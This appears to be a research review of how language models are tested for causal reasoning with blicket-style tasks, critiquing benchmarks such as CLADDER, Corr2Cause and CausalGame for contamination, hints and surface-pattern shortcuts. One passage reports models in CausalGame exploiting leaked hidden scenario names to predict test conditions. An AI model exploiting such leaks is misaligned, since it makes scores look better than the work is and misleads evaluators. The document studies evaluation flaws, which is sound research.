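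A skewed prior can't easily explain GPT-4o's remaining errors either. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation that starts at 1% rises to 100% once the evidence rules out all the others. A preference for OR rules would still matter if the model assigned AND rules zero probability or allowed for the machine sometimes misfiring. Otherwise, the model must have misread the records or reasoned badly from them. GPT-4o did misread a record in at least one trial, when it wrote that an object had turned on the machine by itself.

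The all-or-nothing scoring makes a low error rate look higher. A model that gets each of the eight answers right 97% of the time would pass only 78% of trials if its mistakes were independent.

The experiment may also understate the importance of inference in the full game. Players choose each test based on what they think the earlier tests showed, so a model that misreads the third result may waste the fourth test. The wasted test looks like poor exploration, although the original mistake was in inference. Asking the model for its current guess before every test, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, would help show where it first went wrong.

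### The same question with noisy data

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a similar experiment with newer models and a harder problem. The model has to find which variables directly affect an outcome, with a limited budget for observations and experiments. The data are noisy, and the variables have random names so the model can't guess the answer from the names.

The main difficulty is that a variable can affect the outcome indirectly. Suppose X changes Z, and Z changes the outcome. Changing X will then change the outcome, although X is not a direct cause. The model can test whether X is a direct cause by holding Z fixed while it changes X.

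The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ready-made experimental data on 15 networks of variables. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 networks when the experiments had held the other variables fixed, but in 9 when the experiments had let them vary. It could have obtained better data in both conditions, so some of its errors in the second condition probably came from not noticing that the evidence was inadequate. With only 15 networks, though, the difference could be due to chance (p is between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on which networks it got right).

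Across 3,779 trials with 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to how the models gathered evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. This figure probably overstates the role of exploration, because the scoring checks the steps in order and assigns each error to the first step that failed. If a model never tested a variable, the error counts as poor exploration, even if the model would also have misread the result. Better evidence would therefore not necessarily remove 94.5% of the errors.

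Some of the model's poor exploration came from buying too much data at once. When the researchers limited how much it could buy at a time, the share of networks it solved rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of trials with at least one properly controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. The model could therefore run controlled experiments, but it usually didn't without the limit. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in 2026, ran them without help and reached 100%, so not all current models have this weakness.

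A smaller study suggests that the problem is inference. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked models to draw all the causal arrows in a network, and scored them on how many of their arrows were right and how many of the true arrows they found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% when it could only observe and 31.7% when it could also run experiments. Guessing scored 23.6%. Extra data should not make a careful reasoner worse on average, and Deb and colleagues suggest that the model changed correct arrows after seeing the experimental results. However, the study used only 48 networks, so the drop of about four points could be chance.

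### Making the model list its explanations

GX-Chen and colleagues closed the gap between the two rules by having GPT-4o first write 16 to 96 possible rules as short programs. Before each test, GPT-4o saw the programs that still fitted the results and chose a test to rule some out. If none were left, it wrote new ones. It could still see the remaining programs when it answered the questions about blickets.

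With this method, GPT-4o also no longer explored more under one rule than the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the method as flattening the model's prior, because every program on the list has equal weight. But the model still writes the list, so if it wrote 80 OR programs and 16 AND programs, OR rules would have 83% of the weight.

The list may have worked mainly because it was long. With eight objects, there are only 64 different rules that involve one or two blickets: 8 for single objects (where the OR and AND rules are the same), 28 for pairs under the OR rule and 28 for pairs under the AND rule. Every machine in the game had two blickets, so a list of 64 short rules could include the right answer before the first test.

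The closed gap doesn't show that a skewed prior was the original problem. Besides mentioning the AND rule, the instructions tell the model to look for tests that disprove explanations, which could improve its exploration. The software also keeps track of the results, so a model that misremembers a test is less likely to keep a wrong explanation. To find out whether the prior was the problem, researchers would need to add these changes one at a time, starting with only the mention of the AND rule.

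Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave the software even more of the work:

| Step | GX-Chen and colleagues | Piriyakulkij and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Write possible explanations | Model | Model |
| Check them against the results | Software | Software |
| Weigh them | Software, all equally | Software, using Bayes' rule and favouring short explanations |
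| Choose the next test | Model | Software, from the model's suggestions |
| Give the final answer | Model | Software |

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was tested on a version of ACRE with eight objects. In each of 20 problems, it saw one trial, ran seven tests, and then predicted whether each combination of objects would turn on the light. The model alone got every prediction right in none of the problems. With the full method, it did so in 7, and with a simpler method, in which it wrote and revised its explanations only after all the tests, it did so in 3. The improvement from 0 to 7 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 3 and 7 could be.

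The researchers then studied the choice of tests separately, using Zendo, a game in which players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. They changed only how the method chose the next scene. Players then judged whether each of eight new scenes followed the rule, so guessing would get four right on average.

| How the method chose its tests | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
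| The model chose | 4.72 |
| At random | 5.84 |
| Software chose the most informative of the model's suggestions | 6.55 |

The tests the model chose were worse than random ones. Its suggestions didn't help either, since the software scored 6.55 whether it chose from them or from ten random scenes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that the model was good at proposing and revising rules but not at choosing experiments.

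In both studies, the model and the software did the reasoning together. The models could often write down the right explanation, so their failures without the software don't mean they were incapable of producing it. But the results don't show that the models could have weighed the explanations or kept track of the evidence alone. A child at a blicket detector has to do all of these things herself, so a fair comparison with children would use the model's score without the software.

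### Explanations that nobody mentioned

A model can also fail because it never generates the right explanation. Alderete and colleagues tested this with unannounced rule changes, misfires and order effects. They ran 1,085 trials with up to three versions of the system. The first was Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. The second added the written procedure for testing objects and combinations. The third also added a monitor, in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the recent moves for signs of anything unusual.

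The clearest comparison comes from the harder rule change, in which the machine switched from needing two blickets to needing three others. Each version played 50 trials:

| Version | Correct in all trials | Correct after seeing evidence of the change | Answered before seeing any such evidence, after the rule had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 |
| With the procedure | 34 of 50 (68%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 14 |
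| With the procedure and monitor | 45 of 50 (90%) | 41 of 43 (95%) | 3 |

In the remaining trials, the model answered before the rule changed, so its answer was correct.

Alderete and colleagues report that the procedure accounts for 94% of the gain in accuracy. This figure uses only the middle column of results:

(93.9 − 73.3) / (95.3 − 73.3) = 20.6 / 22.0 ≈ 94%

Across all trials, the procedure alone slightly lowered accuracy, from 70% to 68%. Accuracy rose only after the researchers added the monitor. The procedure led the model to activate the machine more often, which triggered the rule change more often, but the model then often answered before running another test. The monitor kept the model testing longer.

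Leaving out trials in which the model could not have known the answer is reasonable. But the researchers chose this measure after seeing results from earlier runs, and the 94% comes from only 150 of the 1,085 trials. The exclusions also make the comparison less fair. Each version affects which trials remain, so the 30 left for the model alone may differ from the 43 left for the full system.

Results with the monitor don't show that the model can discover a new kind of rule, because the monitor's messages suggest what the new rule might be. When the monitor detects signs of a rule change, it sends a message that "the causal rule appears to have changed" and suggests investigating. Other messages suggest that order may matter or that the machine may be unreliable. The researchers wrote these messages in advance, and they match the three surprises in the benchmark. The model therefore has to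 recognise when a suggestion is useful, which is easier than thinking of it.

The model's main problem with rule changes was probably not a missing explanation. Working alone, it nearly always found the easier new rule once it had seen evidence of a change. In the harder version, its errors after seeing such evidence never repeated the old answer, so it had apparently noticed the change but had not worked out which objects now mattered. The model could therefore adapt without a monitor's warning, although Alderete and colleagues call the warning necessary because one came before every success of the full system.

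Naming the possibility did not reliably help with the other two surprises:

| Machine | Model alone | With the procedure | With the procedure and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right objects work 70% of the time | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Order matters | 20% | Not tested | 30% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so neither the fall from 77% to 73% nor the rise from 20% to 30% is reliable. On the misfiring machine, the monitor warned of unreliable results in 77% of trials, but accuracy did not improve. The model seems to have difficulty acting on the warning.

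The low scores when order mattered may be due more to that version of the game than to the model. In an earlier run with five objects, all three versions of the system did about as well as possible. The later test was much harder, even though it used only four objects and gave the model more moves.

The paper mentions a production version of this system, so the researchers' employer, Amigo AI, has an interest in showing that it works. But the researchers also report the conditions in which it did not help even after several attempts to improve it, which makes the positive results somewhat more credible. All the results come from one family of models.

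### Trouble with the test itself

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. A child may know the answer but forget one of the trials or misunderstand the question. Babies aged 6 to 9 months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

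In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They tested each ability in two ways. For grammar, for example, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, and they also measured which sentence it assigned a higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand a question. For reasoning, they had the model either write an answer or choose between given answers.

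Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the difference was usually larger for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically reliable for three of the four abilities. The exception was resisting an obvious but wrong answer to a puzzle. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points in its training, two abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests than on the more demanding ones.

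None of the study's tasks involved causes, so it can't show how much task demands lower scores on blicket tests. Its results are still a reason to distrust low scores from small or old models, such as LaMDA's 0.88 out of 5 on the written blicket tasks. The effect may be smaller in current models, which are much larger than most of those in the study, but long records of tests could still lower their scores.

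Some of the blicket studies account for the effect of wording. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of their instructions. The first used an everyday description, and the second added that blickets have "blicketness" inside them, as in the experiment with children. The third also defined blickets mathematically, as objects whose position and the state of the light are not independent. Even each model's best results were often poor, so one badly chosen description is unlikely to explain them.

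The mathematical definition can also fail, however, if a player always moves object 3 together with a real blicket. Object 3 will then coincide with the light in every test, and a model that applied the definition would wrongly call it a blicket. The definition works only if the player has tried the objects in enough different combinations, so it could encourage the counting that blicket tests are meant to detect.

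To measure the effect of memory and format on a newer model, researchers could present the oracle's records in several ways. One version could describe each move in a sentence, as the game does now. Another could be a table with one row per test, showing everything on the machine and whether the light was on. Both versions would contain the same evidence, so a higher score with the table would mean that the model had trouble keeping track of the objects. A third version could use pictures. To check whether the model can identify the objects in them, researchers could separately ask which ones are on the machine.

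Hu and Frank point out that making a test less demanding is different from making it easier. Whether a hint removes an unrelated difficulty depends on what the test is meant to measure. Telling a model that the machine may follow an AND rule is fair if the researcher wants to know whether the model can identify blickets under a known set of rules, but it gives away part of the answer if the researcher wants to know whether the model can discover the rule.

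## What a model's success on these tests shows

GPT-5 solved 46 of the 48 problems in the game by Samiei and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the standard blicket game every time. A model that couldn't follow the instructions or keep track of its tests would not score this high. But the scores don't show how the models found the answers. A model might rely on text about blickets in its training data, on help from the instructions, or on a pattern in the questions that has nothing to do with causes.

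### Having read about blickets

Some of the language models tested in 2023 cited blicket papers in their answers. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, in *INTUIT*, warn that tests from the psychology literature are often already in training text. Samiei and colleagues left four people with prior experience out of their analyses, but excluding language models for the same reason would probably leave none to test.

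This reading helps more on some tests than on others. Lucas and colleagues always used the same trials, so a model could have memorized that D is a blicket after the AND training. In the interactive games, where software chooses the blickets for each trial, a model could still have learned that the rule is usually OR or AND, and that it should test objects alone and then in pairs.

Samiei and colleagues renamed the objects "nexioms" to reduce this advantage, but they describe the task as functionally equivalent to the classic one. The player still uses a machine to find out which of a few objects an invented word applies to. Anyone who had read one blicket paper would recognise the task and could apply what they had learned about solving it.

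A direct check would be to give the same models the same problems in both wordings. Samiei and colleagues used only the new wording. Their scores can't be compared with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, who kept the word "blicket", because the models and games also differ.

Models' scores on CLADDER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities, hardly changed when nonsense words replaced the nouns. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) later found that patterns in the numbers and phrasing predict many of the answers, whatever the nouns are. A model that does equally well with nexioms and blickets isn't relying on the word "blicket", but it could still be relying on other patterns in the questions.

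A better-disguised test would use a story without a machine, a less familiar rule, and matched problems, which are nearly identical but have different answers. Prunty and colleagues wrote matched problems about everyday situations. In one, somebody either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it. The rest of the story and the answer options stay the same, so a model that always predicts that fragile things will break gets one version wrong.

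Researchers can also write questions from text that is newer than a model's training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions written from text published after 1 January 2024. All four did worse than on older benchmarks, and the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, scored below 70% on the harder version.

Chi and colleagues blame the drop mainly on the text being new to the models. But their questions also came with a background passage, and the harder version included misleading causal claims, so the questions may have been more difficult. A fairer comparison would use the same method to write questions from text published before and after the training cut-off. More recent models may also have trained on the 2024 text, so it may not be new to them.

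### Being told the rules

The problem is much easier for a player who knows that the machine follows either an OR rule or an AND rule. Four objects can go on the machine in 15 combinations, not counting the empty machine, and each combination could turn it on or leave it off, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible machines. If the player knows the machine must follow one of the two rules, at most 30 possibilities remain, and the player can narrow them down by elimination.

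These numbers exaggerate the help, because nobody would seriously consider most of the 32,768 machines. But naming the AND rule could greatly help a player who would not otherwise consider it. Samiei and colleagues described the rules to people only after they had finished exploring. Their paper does not include the models' instructions, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 also had to explore without this help. Alderete and colleagues described both rules to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start.

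A mistake in another benchmark shows how much a hint can help. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to design drones and find out by experiment what helps the drones survive. Some of the models' reports seemed suspiciously well informed, and the researchers discovered that their software was revealing each scenario's hidden name. One name included the words "trap" and "env shift", and a model correctly guessed from it that conditions would change before the final test.

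Chen and colleagues removed the names and ran the game again. Drone survival had averaged 18.5 percentage points higher in the trials where a model repeated the name in its report than it did without the names. For GLM-5.1, survival was 94% in those trials and 66% without the names. The main results come from the version without names.

Blicket researchers could measure the effect of their hints by running the game with and without a description of the rules. In the version without the description, the model should explain the rule in its own words before it sees any options.

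### Patterns in the questions

Corr2Cause, a benchmark Jin and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 200,000 problems, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Each problem lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then gives a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it is true in every causal network that fits the list.

Suppose A and B are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and C are independent. If there are no hidden causes, A and C must both cause B, so the claim "A causes B" is valid. Now suppose A and C are also correlated, but become independent once you know B. A could cause B, which causes C, but the chain could also run the other way, or B could cause both. The evidence doesn't show which is true, so "A causes B" is invalid.

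The 17 language models in the original study did little better than guessing. Training on the problems raised scores sharply, but the models then failed on reworded versions. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, give these figures from the original study:

| Trained model | Change to the problems | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Paraphrased | 94.7 | 55.5 |
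| GPT-3 | Variables renamed | 85.5 | 47.0 |

The changes didn't affect the causal problem, so the models must have learned to rely heavily on the wording. The score is F1, which combines the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. Accuracy would be misleading because only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time but have an F1 of zero. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older models often rejected every claim. ACRE has a similar problem with systems that favour the answer "undetermined".

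OpenAI's o3-mini later scored 66.3 without training on the benchmark, and 83.8 when Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar split the task into four prompts. In both cases, the prompts explained a standard algorithm for finding causes. The scores therefore show that the model could follow the algorithm fairly well, but not that it would have thought of the algorithm itself. They are from 2025, so they don't show how well current models do.

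CLADDER questions also contain patterns that help predict the answers. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right, roughly as many as current language models. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Language models can learn such patterns from examples. Four open models scored 52% to 64% before training on 2,000 questions, and all four scored above 80% afterward.

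The researchers then removed the description of the causal network and the background conditions, which a formal solution needs. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be reasoning formally about causes. But if comparing two percentages usually gives the right answer, a good reasoner without the network would still score well by making that comparison. The small drop shows that most of the questions don't require the network, but it leaves open whether models use the network when they have it.

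The result of another of their tests is harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when the researchers removed the word "hard" from "hard-working".

The leading models also scored only 49% to 52% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' success on CLADDER depends on patterns specific to that benchmark. However, the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79% on CounterBench, so the two benchmarks must share some patterns. A model that relied on these should have done well on both.

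A simple classifier's score shows how well surface patterns alone can predict the answers, however the models reached theirs. Blicket researchers could publish such a score alongside their models' scores, as Zhang did with a counting program for ACRE. Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping the software that writes the problems private. New problems offer little protection if a model has already learned the software's patterns.

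### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly across repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

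Random mistakes can cause a drop like this even if a model doesn't use a shortcut. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of questions will get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, as will a person who understands the task but slips that often. A shortcut is more likely to produce a pattern of mistakes, such as a wrong answer whenever the right one is "can't tell".

Only 8 of the 544 questions are about causes or hypothetical outcomes, so the 86% does not measure causal reasoning. But blicket studies could report consistency in the same way. GPT-5's 24 AND trials used six arrangements of the blickets, four times each. It failed two trials, so it solved either four or five of the six arrangements every time. By that measure, its score is 67% or 83% instead of 92%.

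In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for models that analyse data, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of attempts and succeeded on all three tries for 94.1% of tasks. The older GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and 70.6%. In a second set, both models scored lower, but GPT-6 was again well ahead. Newer models therefore seem to be more consistent as well as more accurate on at least some causal problems.

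### Other causal problems

If blicket tests measure a general ability, models that do well on them should also do well on other causal problems. CausalGame is a demanding check of this because it includes hidden common causes, which blicket tasks leave out. A model can experiment with up to 200 drones before submitting a final design, which the software then tests on 1,000 drones.

In one scenario, a working antenna attracts enemies, so drones survive more often if a storm has destroyed their antennas. The model sees only the surviving drones, many of which have damaged antennas. The obvious response is to strengthen the antennas, but that makes the drones less likely to survive.

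Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 30 models, with 68.0% of its drones surviving on average. The best possible designs reached 78% to 85%, and a model usually needed 75% to win. MBZUAI, the university that led the study, reports in *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) that all 30 models averaged between 59% and 68%. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score on the standard blicket game, so a perfect score on that game does not guarantee success when the data are biased or a cause is hidden.

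Chen and colleagues compared CausalGame scores with scores on six other benchmarks, none of them a blicket test. The correlation was below 0.35 for five of them and 0.48 for the sixth, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests largely fail to measure causal thinking. But the models' CausalGame scores are so close together that chance variation could hide a stronger relationship. Even scores on the game's two versions, one interactive and one with a single prompt, correlated at only 0.65.

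In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues studied a simpler kind of causal inference. They compared four models from 2023 and 2024 with 48 adults from an earlier experiment. The prompt stated that two things each cause a third. For example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion might each cause high social mobility. Given a description of a society, the models then rated how likely one of the causes was, from 0 to 100.

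If urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high mobility, then learning that a highly mobile society is also highly urbanised should make low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. This inference is called explaining away, and backward blocking uses the same logic. People made the inference only weakly. Gemini 1.5 Pro made it more strongly, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus judged the other cause more likely instead of less. On other questions, three of the four models correctly treated the two causes as independent, but people did not. Correlations between the models' answers and people's ranged from 0.39 to 0.76.

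GPT-4o gave mostly sensible answers in this study, where the prompt gave the causal structure, but struggled with the AND rule in the game by GX-Chen and colleagues, where it had to discover the rule. This may explain the difference in performance, although results from one model are not enough to be sure.

Neither CausalGame nor the study by Dettki and colleagues included a blicket test, so they can't show how well blicket scores predict other causal reasoning. To measure that, researchers would need to give many models both a blicket test and other tests of causal reasoning. The blicket test would also have to be hard enough that the models' scores differ.

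### What would count as causal reasoning

If a model passes a well-controlled test every time, some researchers would say it can reason about causes, while others would want evidence of how it reached its answers.

Kelly and colleagues judge reliability only by whether a model consistently gives correct answers. By this standard, consistent success on varied blicket problems would count as the ability itself. The main argument for this standard is practical. A wide enough range of problems should eventually expose a faulty method, and if no problem exposes the fault, it is hard to see what difference it makes.

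Chi and colleagues focus more on how a model reaches its answer. They distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge the model already has, from "level-2" reasoning, which can work out something new. They argue that current models are limited to level 1, partly because language models learn to predict each word from earlier ones, and word order need not match causal order. "The school closed because it rained", for instance, puts the effect first. But they acknowledge that a model can learn the right relationship from seeing it expressed in different ways, so the training method doesn't establish what the model can do.

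CausalGame provides a better reason to look at the process, even for someone who cares only about results. The grades for models' explanations helped predict later performance. Other language models graded each report on whether it identified the hidden mechanism, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Among the designs with 75% to 85% survival during exploration, those with a good causal explanation did 3 points better in the final test, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. A poor report doesn't prove poor reasoning, though, because a model may leave out something it used.

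The history of ape language research shows how much careful study of behaviour can reveal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s thought that chimpanzees were learning to communicate in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Terrace needed good records and a simpler explanation to test, but he did not need to know what was happening in Nim's brain.

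Mistakes can also provide evidence about the process. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, none of them about causes. Tasks that were hard for the children tended to be hard for the better models too, but the match was only modest for individual questions within a task. In mathematics, the models were relatively better at fractions and the children at addition. Two test-takers with the same total score may therefore have different strengths.

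The same dispute applies to children. Nobody can observe a 4-year-old's reasoning directly, and psychologists still disagree about how much of it is association. Children and models should face the same standard of evidence, but researchers have to rule out different explanations for each. For example, a model may have been trained on the published blicket studies, and a child may choose a toy because the lights are fun.

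### A worked set of questions

A test can block most of these shortcuts by asking the same question after different evidence. In this example, a model reads about powders that someone adds to a jar of clear liquid, which may turn blue. The instructions explain that only "active" powders affect the colour and that the same mixture always gives the same result. They don't mention any possible rules. Each version of the test uses one of three:

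| Active powders in the jar | OR rule | AND rule | Exactly-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| One | Blue | Clear | Blue |
| Two or more | Blue | Blue | Clear |

The model does not see this table. It first reads the results for every combination of four practice powders, three active and one inactive, which is enough to tell the three rules apart. It then reads about new powders D, E and F, which follow the same rule, and answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" when asked whether F is active. These are the right answers:

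| Results with the new powders | OR rule | AND rule | Exactly-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: clear. D and E: blue. E and F: blue | Can't tell | Yes | No |
| D and E: blue. E and F: clear | No | No | Can't tell |
| D: clear. E: clear. D, E and F: blue | Yes | Can't tell | Yes |

In the first row, D alone does nothing. Under the OR rule, E must have turned the first mixture blue. E would also turn the second mixture blue by itself, so F could be active or inactive. Under the AND rule, each mixture needs two active powders to turn blue, so F must be active. Under the exactly-one rule, D is inactive and E is active, so F must be inactive, because an active F would have kept the second mixture clear.

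Each answer is correct once under each rule, so knowing the rule isn't enough without the new results. Knowing the new results isn't enough either, because the answer in every row depends on the rule. A model gets credit for a row only if it answers all three versions correctly:

| Strategy | Single answers right | Whole rows right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "can't tell" | 3 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Answer "yes" if the liquid usually turned blue with F in it | 5 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
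| Always assume an OR rule | 5 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
| Recognise OR and AND rules, but treat the exactly-one rule as OR | 7 of 9 | 1 of 3 |

A model could learn the last strategy from blicket papers, most of which use only OR and AND rules. That strategy gets 78% of individual answers right, so a researcher who reported only that figure could easily miss the problem. Random guessing has a 1 in 27 chance of getting a whole row right.

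Nine questions are too few for a benchmark, and rewording them many times would add little independent evidence, as with BabyReasoningBench. The researchers would need to write new stories, use new patterns of results, and change the powder names, trial order and answer order each time. They should keep some patterns private and train a simple classifier on the rest. If the classifier does well on the private patterns, the questions still contain a shortcut.

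Running the same problems with a blicket machine would show whether the familiar story helps, and naming the three rules in another version would show how much that hint helps. Separate questions about what was in the jar would test whether the model can follow the trials. Researchers should also run each problem several times and report how often a model gets a whole row right on every attempt.

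When the right answer is "can't tell", the model should also choose another test. Adding F alone to a fresh jar would show whether it is active under the OR and exactly-one rules. Under the AND rule, the liquid would stay clear whether or not F was active, so a model that always recommends testing the uncertain powder alone would fail this problem. The model would have to test F with D and then, if the liquid stayed clear, with E.
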